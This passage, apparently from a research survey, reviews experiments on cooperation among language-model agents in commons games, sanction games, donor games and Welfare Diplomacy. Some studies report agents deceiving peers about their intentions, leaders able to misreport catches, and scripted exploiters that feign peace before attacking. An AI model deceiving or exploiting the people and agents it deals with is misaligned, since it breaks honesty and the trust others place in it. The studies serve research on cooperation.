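| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Yes, because the code admits only five named agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Agents can agree on any limit, but conditions never change |
| Users take part in making the rules | Partly, since agents discuss limits but cannot make them binding |
| Monitoring of the resource and its users | Yes, free and without error |
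| Graduated sanctions, mild at first and harsher for repeat offenders | No |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Only the monthly chat |
| Outside authorities that let users organize themselves | No outside authority of any kind |
| Several layers of organization for large resources | No, there is one lake and one group |

Some of these simplifications make cooperation easier than in a real commons, where users have to keep strangers out and spend time or money watching one another. Others make it harder, because the villagers Ostrom described could fine a neighbour, while an agent in GovSim can only complain or overfish in return. Survival rates in GovSim could therefore be higher or lower than the same agents would achieve with a real resource.

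Users in real commons also differ in wealth and power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that GovSim gives all agents the same role and right to fish, and adds an agent that may legally take everything the others leave. Real fishers don't know exactly how much fish there is, whereas GovSim's prompt gives the current stock to the tonne, explains that it doubles, and works through an example. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) drew the growth factor at random between 1 and 3 each month, and agents learned it only after fishing. At 1, nothing grows back, while at 3, a full lake recovers from a catch of 66 tonnes.

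That study also changed the monitoring. Agents elect a leader based on a proposed fishing policy. Only the leader sees everyone's catches, and the leader can report them to the group truthfully or not. Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6% and total welfare by 55.4%. A leader who can lie about catches is closer to real politics than GovSim's infallible mayor, but a simulation with one leader and no courts is still much simpler than a real village.

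SanctSim, a public-goods game, lets agents choose whether to join a group that can punish free-riders. Rehm let agents write their own sanctions for the lake. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, the code tests it on a copy of the lake, and the agents see the predicted effects and vote. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings around or expel a member. With laws, the share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake's capacity fell to 56 tonnes, enough to feed only four of the five agents, that share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

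Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, but rarely passed such laws. Their votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law. When Rehm held new votes on one expulsion law from an earlier run, it passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after a sentence about duty to the community and in 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. A test of whether company agents would sanction one another would therefore have to present the decision in the form those agents receive it.

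Rehm's version has something like Ostrom's outside authority. A checker rejects any law that creates money from nothing or sets a catch limit too low to live on, and the agents cannot vote the checker away.

### Norms without a payoff table

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS, 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues object that GovSim gives its agents too much information. Agents that know exactly how catches turn into income may repeat a strategy from their training data, whereas real users of a shared resource have to learn the consequences from experience and from one another.

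Their agents therefore receive no payoff table and are not told the sustainable catch. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the current stock. It consumes a fixed amount every round and starves if its wealth falls below zero. It can spend some of its wealth to punish another agent, and it sees how some of its peers have done. Each agent also proposes a rule in plain language. The agents vote on the proposals, and the code sends the winning text to everyone. No program checks compliance, so the agents judge it themselves.

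The stock also recovers much more slowly than in GovSim. The next stock is R + r × R × (1 − R/K), where R is the stock left after fishing, K is the lake's capacity and r is the growth rate. If the capacity is 100 and 50 is left after fishing, the stock grows to 55 at the study's "harsh" rate of 0.2 and to 65 at its "rich" rate of 0.6. In GovSim it would double to 100.

Gupta and colleagues ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, starting the agents with altruistic beliefs, selfish beliefs or a mixture. In the harsh environment, altruistic beliefs helped the larger models, while smaller ones tended to collapse early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich environment, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes fished too little and starved. Gupta and colleagues count the first starvation as a collapse, so fishing too little can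 be a failure in their experiment, whereas in GovSim it is only inefficient. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich environment. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds.

The researchers then tested three of the models with parts of the system removed. Societies with neither voting nor a view of their peers' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only imitation lasted 17.6 rounds and those with only voting lasted 27.1, compared with an average of 21.0 across all versions. Voting alone sometimes did better than the complete system, particularly after selfish starts, perhaps because agents in the complete system copied whoever had recently profited most from overfishing.

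This experiment is less scripted than GovSim only in that the agents work out the consequences of fishing and write the rules themselves. The researchers supply the vote, the option to punish, and the initial beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". The experiment shows which norms agents choose once they have a procedure for choosing, but not whether they would set one up.

Gupta and colleagues call their framework "ecologically valid", citing as evidence that it reproduces known patterns of human cooperation, such as the decline in cooperation when punishment stops. But they obtained those patterns from agents with hand-written rules, and the language models they tested afterward departed from some of them. Mixed groups did best in the rich environment when the agents followed written rules, but not consistently when the agents were language models.

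## Experiments that vary moves, turns, messages and information

Gupta and colleagues' commons differs from GovSim in several ways, so comparing survival in the two does not show which difference mattered. Other experiments change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Most vary the moves open to the agents, the order in which they act, the messages they can send, or what they know about the rules.

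### Moves

Adding a move to a game can change which choice earns an agent more. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so a fine of more than 2 makes cooperation the better choice. But imposing the fine lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent does better if another one does it. Game theorists call an agent that cooperates but never punishes a second-order free rider. Punishment also destroys wealth, so a group that punishes too much can end up poorer than a group that cannot punish at all. Letting agents leave a group can help or hurt cooperation, because cooperators can leave free riders behind and free riders can leave a group that has begun to punish. Refusing to help an agent that has not helped others is the sanction that lowers the punisher's payoff least.

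*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests refusal with a donor game. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. Each round, the code pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give. The recipient gets twice that amount, and agents switch roles in the next round. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain from giving only if later donors reward its record. Donors see what share of wealth the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share that agent's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

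After the twelve rounds, the six richest agents pass to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for a total of ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes see this as an idealized picture of users replacing agents that perform badly.

The study measured cooperation by the average wealth at the end of a game, which exaggerates differences in generosity because gifts compound. Agents end with an average of about 53 units if every donor gives a quarter of its wealth each time, about 394 if every donor gives half, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything. A model that is somewhat more generous than another can therefore score many times higher.

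In five runs per model, average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. The Claude runs varied greatly, although they differed only in random seed. Cooperation took off in three of them, where first-generation donors gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their wealth, but not in the other two, where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society inevitably ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are enough to suggest a threshold but too few to locate it, and a researcher who had run Claude only once could have reported either outcome.

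A second version let donors punish recipients by spending some amount to destroy twice as much of the recipient's wealth. Average wealth rose substantially with Claude, fell substantially with Gemini and barely changed with GPT-4o. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and impoverished one another. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06%, so punishment itself can hardly explain their gain. The threat of punishment might explain it, or the sentence added to the prompt, which warned agents that others might punish them too. A version that kept the warning but removed the option to punish would help separate these explanations.

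It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes in cooperation. New agents in the Claude runs were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so cooperation could drift up or down even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in its own experiment by adding a neutral condition without selection.

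The donor game leaves agents to write their own strategies. In a 2025 experiment on punishment, the researchers wrote them instead. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents on Llama 3 70B eat out in two groups of four and split the bill, so that each was tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' cost. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

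- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, the code compares an agent with a randomly chosen one and may switch it to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^−(B − A)), where A is the agent's payoff and B is the other's. An agent 2 points behind switches 88% of the time, and one 2 points ahead switches 12% of the time.

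When the prompt did not state the cost of punishment, reluctant cooperators took over in both starting populations. When punishing cost 1 and being punished cost 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced them. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that simulations with language models can replicate the mathematical model. Their agents always followed their assigned strategies when choosing meals. But a fixed formula determined how those strategies spread, so the experiment mostly shows that the language model can carry out written rules and provides little evidence about whether agents would punish unprompted. The study ran each of its six conditions only once.

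SanctSim lets agents decide whether to punish. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted it from a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Each agent then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which the code multiplies by 1.6 and shares out equally. Members of the sanctioning group can then spend tokens on one another. A token spent on reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes away 3. The agents cannot talk, and the code reshuffles their names every round, so they cannot build personal reputations.

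| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Share of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
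| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The share of people choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but they mostly rewarded others, whereas people mostly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that such cooperation would last, because it may not be based on an understanding of deterrence.

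Their main finding is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than others. The o1-mini agents often explained in game-theoretic terms why contributing nothing was optimal. But all the reasoning models came from one company, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, giving 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Joining the sanctioning group did not ensure large contributions either, as o3-mini at medium effort always joined but gave little more than half its tokens.

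Punishment can also fail to increase cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play a public-goods game that people had played with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions among people but not among the models, and some agents punished those who had contributed.

### Turns

In a simultaneous game, agents choose without seeing one another's current choice, as they do when GovSim's agents set their catches. In a sequential game, later agents see what earlier ones did. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first and the second can respond in kind, a first player that defects can expect a payoff of 1. If it cooperates, it gets 3 from a partner that reciprocates and 0 from one that doesn't, so it can expect more from cooperating whenever it thinks the chance of reciprocation is above one third. Moving in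 turns can therefore restore cooperation between partners that reciprocate, but it exposes the first player to a partner that always defects.

When agents share a resource, the first mover has the advantage instead, because it can take a large share and leave the others to hold back or let the stock collapse. Rapoport, Budescu and Suleiman (1993), in *Sequential Requests from Randomly Distributed Shared Resources*, found that people who moved early asked for more than people who moved late. Letting the simulated fishers choose one after another would therefore probably make their catches less equal, even if the total stayed the same.

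In the centipede game, two players alternately decide whether to take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. As in a repeated game with a known last round, a first player who reasons backwards from the end will take at once, although both players would earn more by passing for a while. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested several models on two versions of this game with two kinds of prompt. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the version of the game or the prompt did. GPT-5.4 always took from the third decision onwards, whereas GPT-5.1, less than six months older, was more cooperative. These results do not measure how behaviour changes when the same dilemma is switched from simultaneous to sequential moves.

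A simulation can also become sequential by accident. The code usually calls the model for one agent at a time, and if the second agent's prompt includes the first agent's message or move, the agents are no longer playing the simultaneous game the researcher intended. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple safeguard in which the code withholds one agent's message until the other has written its own from the history up to the previous round, then shows both messages to both agents.

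A fixed speaking order is harder to notice. If John always opens the group chat at the lake, the others respond to the catch he suggests, and researchers may attribute the effect to his persona. They may make the same mistake if he always fishes first. Randomizing the order between runs would separate the effect of his persona from that of his position. Even the order in which a prompt lists two possible actions can affect the choice, so such details are worth checking.

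### Messages

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't affect payoffs and aren't binding. Standard theory predicts that cheap talk lets players reach the outcome that is best for both in a stag hunt, but doesn't change how they play the prisoner's dilemma. Consider a stag hunt in which two players get 5 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the one who chose A gets nothing. A player who announces A and is believed gains by choosing A, since 5 is more than 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who promises to cooperate and is believed gains by breaking the promise.

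The language-model results fit the first half of this prediction. In a pilot study, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) had groups of four play a stag hunt with or without a one-word message. With the message, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups of two pairs from the same model family. The difference between the groups without messages also suggests that agents coordinate more easily in silence when they come from the same family.

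The second half of the prediction does not hold for most models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups decided how much to contribute under four levels of communication. Average cooperation was 59% in silence, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages or with every channel open. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95% with every channel open. Qwen's reached only 62%, and its agents deceived the others about their intentions in 20.3% of cases, or 33.5% when messages were public only. Claude's agents were already cooperating, but public messages raised their contributions from 10 to 20.

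Gemini's cooperation was lower with private messages only (31.5%) than with no communication (55.5%). The study's explanation is that private channels allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while a public message can set a norm that others follow. Cooperation among agents from different companies sharing a server pool could therefore depend on whether they negotiate in a common log or in separate conversations.

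Agents can also learn how much they can safely take by talking with more capable agents, a benefit separate from trust. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, GPT-4o mini agents overfished in the first month, then cut their catch to a sustainable level after talking with agents running on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 Turbo, although the first month's damage was sometimes too great to repair. GovSim's own test found that removing communication raised overuse, but it cannot distinguish between these two benefits.

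People who already understand a resource may gain less from talking. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups gathering apples that regrow usually finished with some left, whether or not they could communicate. Language-model groups tended to use up all the apples.

Few experiments compare binding with non-binding agreements. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (2025) describes a design that does. Agents discuss how much each should contribute to a public good. Then either the code merges their votes into one amount that everyone must contribute, or each agent decides alone after reading the discussion. The paper argues that individual decisions can work better when conditions change, because some agents may contribute extra to cover a shortfall. But others can then free-ride on them, which the merged vote prevents.

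#### Relations and networks

A connection between two agents in a simulation can mean that they may talk, that one affects the other's payoff, or that one likes the other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) varies only the relations stated in the prompt. In its version of GovSim, the system prompt tells agents which pairs have a good or bad relation. Depending on the condition, the relation concerns attitude (how favourably they regard each other), trust (how far they believe each other) or influence (how they respond to each other's proposals). All agents can still talk to all others.

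With three agents, Shen and colleagues compared entirely good relations with entirely bad ones for four models and three kinds of relation. Sustainability was clearly higher under good relations in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, both with Qwen 3 32B, the direction was uncertain. But good relations did not always beat a prompt that mentioned no relations. With five agents, GPT-4.1 stayed close to its usual score, Llama 3.3 70B often improved, and GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen 3 32B sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

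The shape of the stated network also mattered. With Llama and good influence relations, the score rose by 41.0 points when the relations formed a chain, by 27.2 when they formed a star around one agent, and by 0.3 when they formed a tree. Telling three agents that all their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with saying nothing, so adding such a sentence as a control can itself affect the results.

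These results do not show what happens when a network limits who can speak or play with whom. An experiment that varied the network in which people played found similar long-run cooperation across network shapes, contrary to the theoretical expectation that networks with a few highly connected members promote cooperation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tests language-model agents on the same networks.

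#### Group size

A group's size can affect cooperation without affecting any agent's willingness to cooperate, because in a large group an agent may never receive the information it would act on. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, turn this into a formula. The effect of a mechanism such as gossip in a population of N agents is the sum, over every route by which information reaches a decision, of

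q(N) × Δ(N)

plus any interactions between routes. Here q is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is how much it changes a decision when it does. If a bad report makes agents 60 points less likely to give, and reports reach 75% of decisions, the effect is 45 points. If reports reach 1% of decisions, it is 0.6 points, although the agents have not changed.

Wu and Xiao first tested the idea on agents with hand-written rules. When a victim told four random agents about a selfish partner, the report was available in 75% of relevant decisions in a small population and 1.3% in one a hundred times larger. When the code put the same report in a public record, it was available in about 93% of relevant decisions at every population size. The size at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of agents a report reached multiplied by how long they remembered it. Direct reciprocity,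 in which agents repay particular partners, collapsed at a population of between 20 and 40 randomly paired agents because the same two agents rarely met again.

They then ran a society of language-model agents with one scripted defector. With 8 agents, gossip about the defector led to ten sanctions. With 64, gossip did not reach any decision in 945 opportunities. This test covers only two group sizes, and most of the larger sweeps used hand-written rules, so the evidence is stronger for how group size affects who hears what than for how language models behave in large groups. That effect alone is still a reason not to extend results from five agents at a lake to thousands on a server pool, unless the pool has something like a public record.

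### Information

Agents sharing a server pool would have to guess much of the information that GovSim includes in its prompt. Experiments with people suggest that such uncertainty reduces cooperation.

Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, had people request shares from a common pool. If the requests added up to no more than the pool, everyone got what they had asked for, and otherwise nobody got anything. People requested more when the size of the pool was more uncertain. This can be rational, because under uncertainty a larger request may only reduce the chance of success, when with a known pool it would guarantee failure. Suppose five people share a pool and four of them ask for 100 each. If the pool is exactly 500 and the fifth asks for 300, everyone gets nothing. If the pool is equally likely to be any size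 from 0 to 1,000, its average is still 500, but asking for 100 succeeds half the time and earns 50 on average, while asking for 300 succeeds 30% of the time and earns 90 on average.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found a similar effect when people contribute to avert a disaster. Groups that knew how much they had to contribute usually avoided the disaster, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range for the required amount. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

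*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has language models play a game with the same structure, and its numbers can be used to illustrate the mechanism. Six players hold 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Suppose p is 1 and everyone has planned to contribute 20. If the target is known to be 120, a player who holds back 2 units loses everything. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 180, the planned total of 120 succeeds half the time, so each player can expect 10 units. A player who holds back 2 has about a 48% chance of keeping 22 units, an expected 10.6, and so does better by holding back. The actual game tells players both the target and p, which puts them in the position of Barrett and Dannenberg's better-informed groups.

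Several language-model experiments hide or blur rules, but they don't show how large the effect is. Gupta and colleagues gave their agents no payoff table, but did not compare them with an otherwise identical society that had one. Faulkner and colleagues hid each month's growth factor, but mainly compared groups with and without a leader. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* deliberately withholds the market's rules from its agents because it studies selection among agents that cannot plan strategically. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* comes closest to giving agents false information. Its threshold shifts at random, and agents read contradictory analysts, one warning of a rise to 40 and another insisting that it remains at 30. A clean experiment would run one of these games with the rule stated, hidden and misstated, and keep everything else the same.

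Small changes to the information agents receive can affect how much they cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) replaced the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The overall pattern of cooperation stayed the same, but cooperation was much lower in the range where agents shift from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. In the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes showed donors one round of their partner's record instead of three. Cooperation grew less with Claude, and the weak growth with Gemini disappeared.

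Teo compared a game with a stated number of rounds to one with a stated probability of ending after each round. The largest instruction-tuned Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens out of 20 in the open-ended game, as theory predicts. But it kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt identified the final round, and smaller models reacted to neither the open-ended format nor the final-round notice. Teo interprets this to mean that the larger model recalls a response associated with open-ended games rather than working backwards from the end. If so, hiding the number of rounds in a sandbox would change the model's behaviour through the wording of the prompt, and a deployed agent whose prompt lacks that wording might behave differently again.

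Wording can also affect agents' decisions when the facts are the same. Wu and Xiao told agents either how many others had reported a partner, with the population size stated separately, or the same count with its percentage. Without the percentage, agents reacted to the number of reports but not detectably to population size. When the percentage was included, population size affected their decisions, sharply in one model family and gradually in another. Five reports are a much larger share of 40 agents than of 1,000, so including the percentage can determine whether a sanction appears to weaken as a society grows.

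### Which effects repeat and which depend on the model

Public communication has the most consistent effect. It raised cooperation in GovSim, in the stag hunt and, on average, in the contribution game, though the gain was smallest for Qwen. Private messages alone did not reliably raise cooperation. Agents usually cooperated more when their stated relations were good than when they were bad, and they usually withheld help from a partner with a bad record. In Wu and Xiao's tests, a report that the current partner had kept a donation reduced giving in five of six models, while the same report about a third party had no detectable effect.

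The effect of punishment depends heavily on the model. The option to punish left Claude's agents richer and Gemini's poorer, and it did not improve Qwen 2.5's contributions. Unlike people, the SanctSim agents preferred to reward. Knowing when a game will end has an equally mixed effect. Teo's Qwen models ignored the end point, but Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which a much broader set of models switched to defecting in the last round. Cooperation in that benchmark varied 48-fold between models.

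The level of cooperation is even less stable. Wu and Xiao found that the share of agents giving to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under the same model name. They recommend reporting the model, the date and the format of the information with every cooperation rate. The direction of effects changed less often, but one model version reacted strongly to percentages and another did not.

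For the shared server pool, a researcher has some grounds to expect that a public log of usage and messages would help. She has much weaker grounds for predicting the effect of fines, and none for quoting a cooperation rate from a sandbox. The experiments with people also suggest that users tend to take more from a pool of unknown size, but whether language-model agents do the same has yet to be tested with the other rules held constant.

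## Diplomacy with shared gains

The experiments so far add messages, a record of past conduct or punishment to a simple game, usually one at a time. The board game Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer released in 1959, combines all three. Seven players each run a European power in the years before the First World War and move armies and fleets across a map with 34 supply centres. A power may keep one unit for each centre it holds, so it has to take centres to grow. Before every round of moves, the players negotiate in private. They can promise anything, but no rule makes them keep their promises. Each player then writes orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. There are no dice, and a unit can take a defended province only if another unit supports it, so players usually need allies. The first to hold 18 centres wins.

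### One winner

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argue that standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation because one player can win only if the others lose. France and Germany can help each other for years, but only by taking centres from somebody else, and at most one of them can win outright. The players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so researchers cannot use it to measure how well the group did. Some websites also award points for draws, but they divide a fixed pot, so the total still doesn't change. Mukobi and colleagues expect a skilled player to put much of its effort into deceiving and undermining the others.

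Winning is also weak evidence that an agent can reach agreements. Meta's Cicero played the version with negotiation at a human level in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

### Points for disbanding

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, private talks and simultaneous orders, but changes the players' goal. Each winter, a power receives Welfare Points equal to the number of centres it holds minus the number of units it keeps, and it may keep fewer units than its centres allow. Powers accumulate points over the years and never lose them. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own total, whether or not others collect more.

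The table shows what a power earns over the ten winters of a game if it holds five centres at the end of the first year.

| What the power does | Points |
|---|---|
| Keeps five units throughout | 0 |
| Keeps two units throughout, and nobody attacks | 30 |
| Disbands everything in the first winter, and nobody attacks | 50 |
| Keeps three units for two winters, takes three undefended centres in year two, and nobody responds | 71 |
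| Does the same, but its neighbours rearm and cut it down to two centres in year three | 23 |

The raider earns 2 points in the first winter and 5 in the second. It then disbands and earns 8 a winter if it keeps its gains, or 2 a winter if its neighbours retaliate. Raiding earns more than peace if the chance of retaliation is below about 44%. Disbanding instead of raiding is therefore the better choice only if the other players are likely enough to rearm against a raider, and an agent that disbands without considering this has not understood the game.

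Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable on a much smaller board. Each of at least six players starts with one unit in a home centre and takes a neutral centre next to it on the first turn. All the neutral centres adjoin one another. Under the agreement that the proof considers, every player keeps its unit until the winter of year k and then disbands it, and if anyone cheats, the others rearm and take the cheat's centres. In a game of T years, each player earns

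T + (T − k + 1)

points. In a ten-year game that is 20 points if everybody disarms in year 1 and 11 if everybody waits until year 10. The agreement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it while the others follow it, for every k except T − 2. Disarming earlier is better for all, but it demands more cooperation, because players without armies have to coordinate to punish a cheat.

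The exception shows the effect of a known end date. Suppose the players have agreed to disarm in year 8 of 10. A player that complies earns 2 points in each of the last three winters, or 6 in total. A cheat builds a second unit in year 8 and earns nothing that winter. In year 9 it seizes two undefended centres and earns 2 points, because it has four centres and two units. In year 10 it reaches five centres, disbands and earns 5, for a total of 7. The others cannot rearm until the winter of year 9, which is too late. If the agreed date is year 9, a cheat has only one year and at best earns as much as it would by complying. If the date is year 7 or earlier, the others have time to take the centres back.

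The proof covers only the small board, and Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that similar equilibria exist on the real map. They also acknowledge that a Nash equilibrium unrealistically assumes that players know one another's strategies. Seven agents meeting for the first time would have to find such an agreement and believe the threat behind it.

Players may also disagree about which peace to choose. On the standard map, Mukobi and colleagues expect Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy to disagree in this way over four neutral Balkan centres, since each would prefer the division that gives it more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a matrix game with the same kind of problem, in which two players earn 10 and 7 if both choose A, 7 and 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The rules of that game specify the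 possible agreements, but the four powers have to work out what the possible agreements are before they can bargain over them.

### The agents of 2023

Mukobi and colleagues tested GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. Each model played five games, controlling all seven powers for ten game years with three rounds of messages per turn.

Joint success was measured by Nash welfare, the seventh root of the product of the seven powers' average points per year. If all seven earn 3 points a year, the score is 3. If six earn 3.5 and the seventh earns nothing, the average is still 3 but the score is 0, so gains for the others cannot offset one power's zero. The best possible score, about 4.8 by this formula, comes from a scripted policy in which six powers peacefully take five centres each, Italy takes four, and all disband in the first winter.

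GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that picks moves at random, but many of the other agents did not. Mukobi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agents took far fewer centres from one another under the welfare rules than in the standard game. Welfare was higher when agents had more rounds of messages, and preventing them from sending messages lowered it considerably.

The two games differed in the advice given to agents as well as in their payoffs. The prompt for Welfare Diplomacy told agents with strong peaceful alliances that they "might do well to actively disband some of your militaries", so the fall in conquest could come from either the payoffs or the advice. Mukobi and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the prompt, but mostly on Claude Instant 1.2, which scored below the random policy with every version.

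#### Exploiters

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the agents with exploiters. An exploiter plays as peaceful GPT-4 until the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or until three years have passed. It then tries to conquer as much as possible, using a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on the standard game without messages. Once it holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it returns to GPT-4's play, disbands its units and collects points.

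A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The other agents often disbanded units while a neighbour was attacking, and did not organize a joint defence. In one game, England had no units left and had lost a home centre to Germany, yet it praised Germany in its private reasoning for keeping its non-aggression pacts. In another, Turkey had lost all its centres but said it was optimistic about the collective commitment to peace.

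The evidence that exploiters gain is stronger than the evidence for how much they gain. Mukobi and colleagues played one game for each exploiting power or pair and reported the largest gain, which tends to overstate a typical exploiter's gain. Two exploiters each gained less than a single exploiter did, because they had to share the conquered centres.

According to the equilibrium argument, these agents benefited from peace without the threat that makes it stable. The uniform groups at the simulated lake had a similar weakness, because a single member who planned to exploit them could ruin a perfect score.

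### Diplomacy experiments of 2025 and 2026

All these models are now several generations old, and later work has used the game for other purposes. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores planning, social reasoning and team collaboration across six strategy games, including this one, StarCraft II and Werewolf.

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation errors. Gemma 4 31B played all seven powers in four-year games, with five runs per condition. Groups that could exchange meaningful messages reached higher Nash welfare than groups that were silent or exchanged random text, consistent with the 2023 result. In some conditions the powers spoke two different languages, and a model translated messages between them. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but failed orders and clashes varied more, and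 tended to rise with Arabic and French and fall with German. The translators sometimes rendered "disarmament" as "armament", and games with more such errors had more clashes, although this is only a correlation. The games included no exploiters, so they do not test whether a newer model would rearm against one.

Other recent experiments use the standard game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) scores agents by the centres and regions they hold, and *DipLLM* (2025) reports how often a fine-tuned model wins or survives without messages. All these measures reward agents for doing well against the others. Duffy and colleagues' experiments are more useful here because they suggest another explanation for the peaceful play of 2023.

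In Duffy and colleagues' main test, each model plays France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Models often ordered their units to stay put, although armies win the standard game by moving. With the early prompt, Mistral-Small held its position in 58.9% of orders. Prompts that pressed it to attack cut this to 24.1%, and similar prompts raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little writing on Diplomacy strategy. A merely passive agent would do badly in standard Diplomacy but fairly well in Welfare Diplomacy, as long as nobody attacks it. High Nash welfare could therefore reflect a lack of military skill as well as a willingness to cooperate. Consistent with this, the language models that Mukobi and colleagues prompted to exploit the others did so much less effectively than the trained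 policy.

Messages may also restrain strong players. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not talk, but by only 0.65 when they could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, negotiation changed o3's behaviour in a way that lowered its score, because the score rewards conquest.

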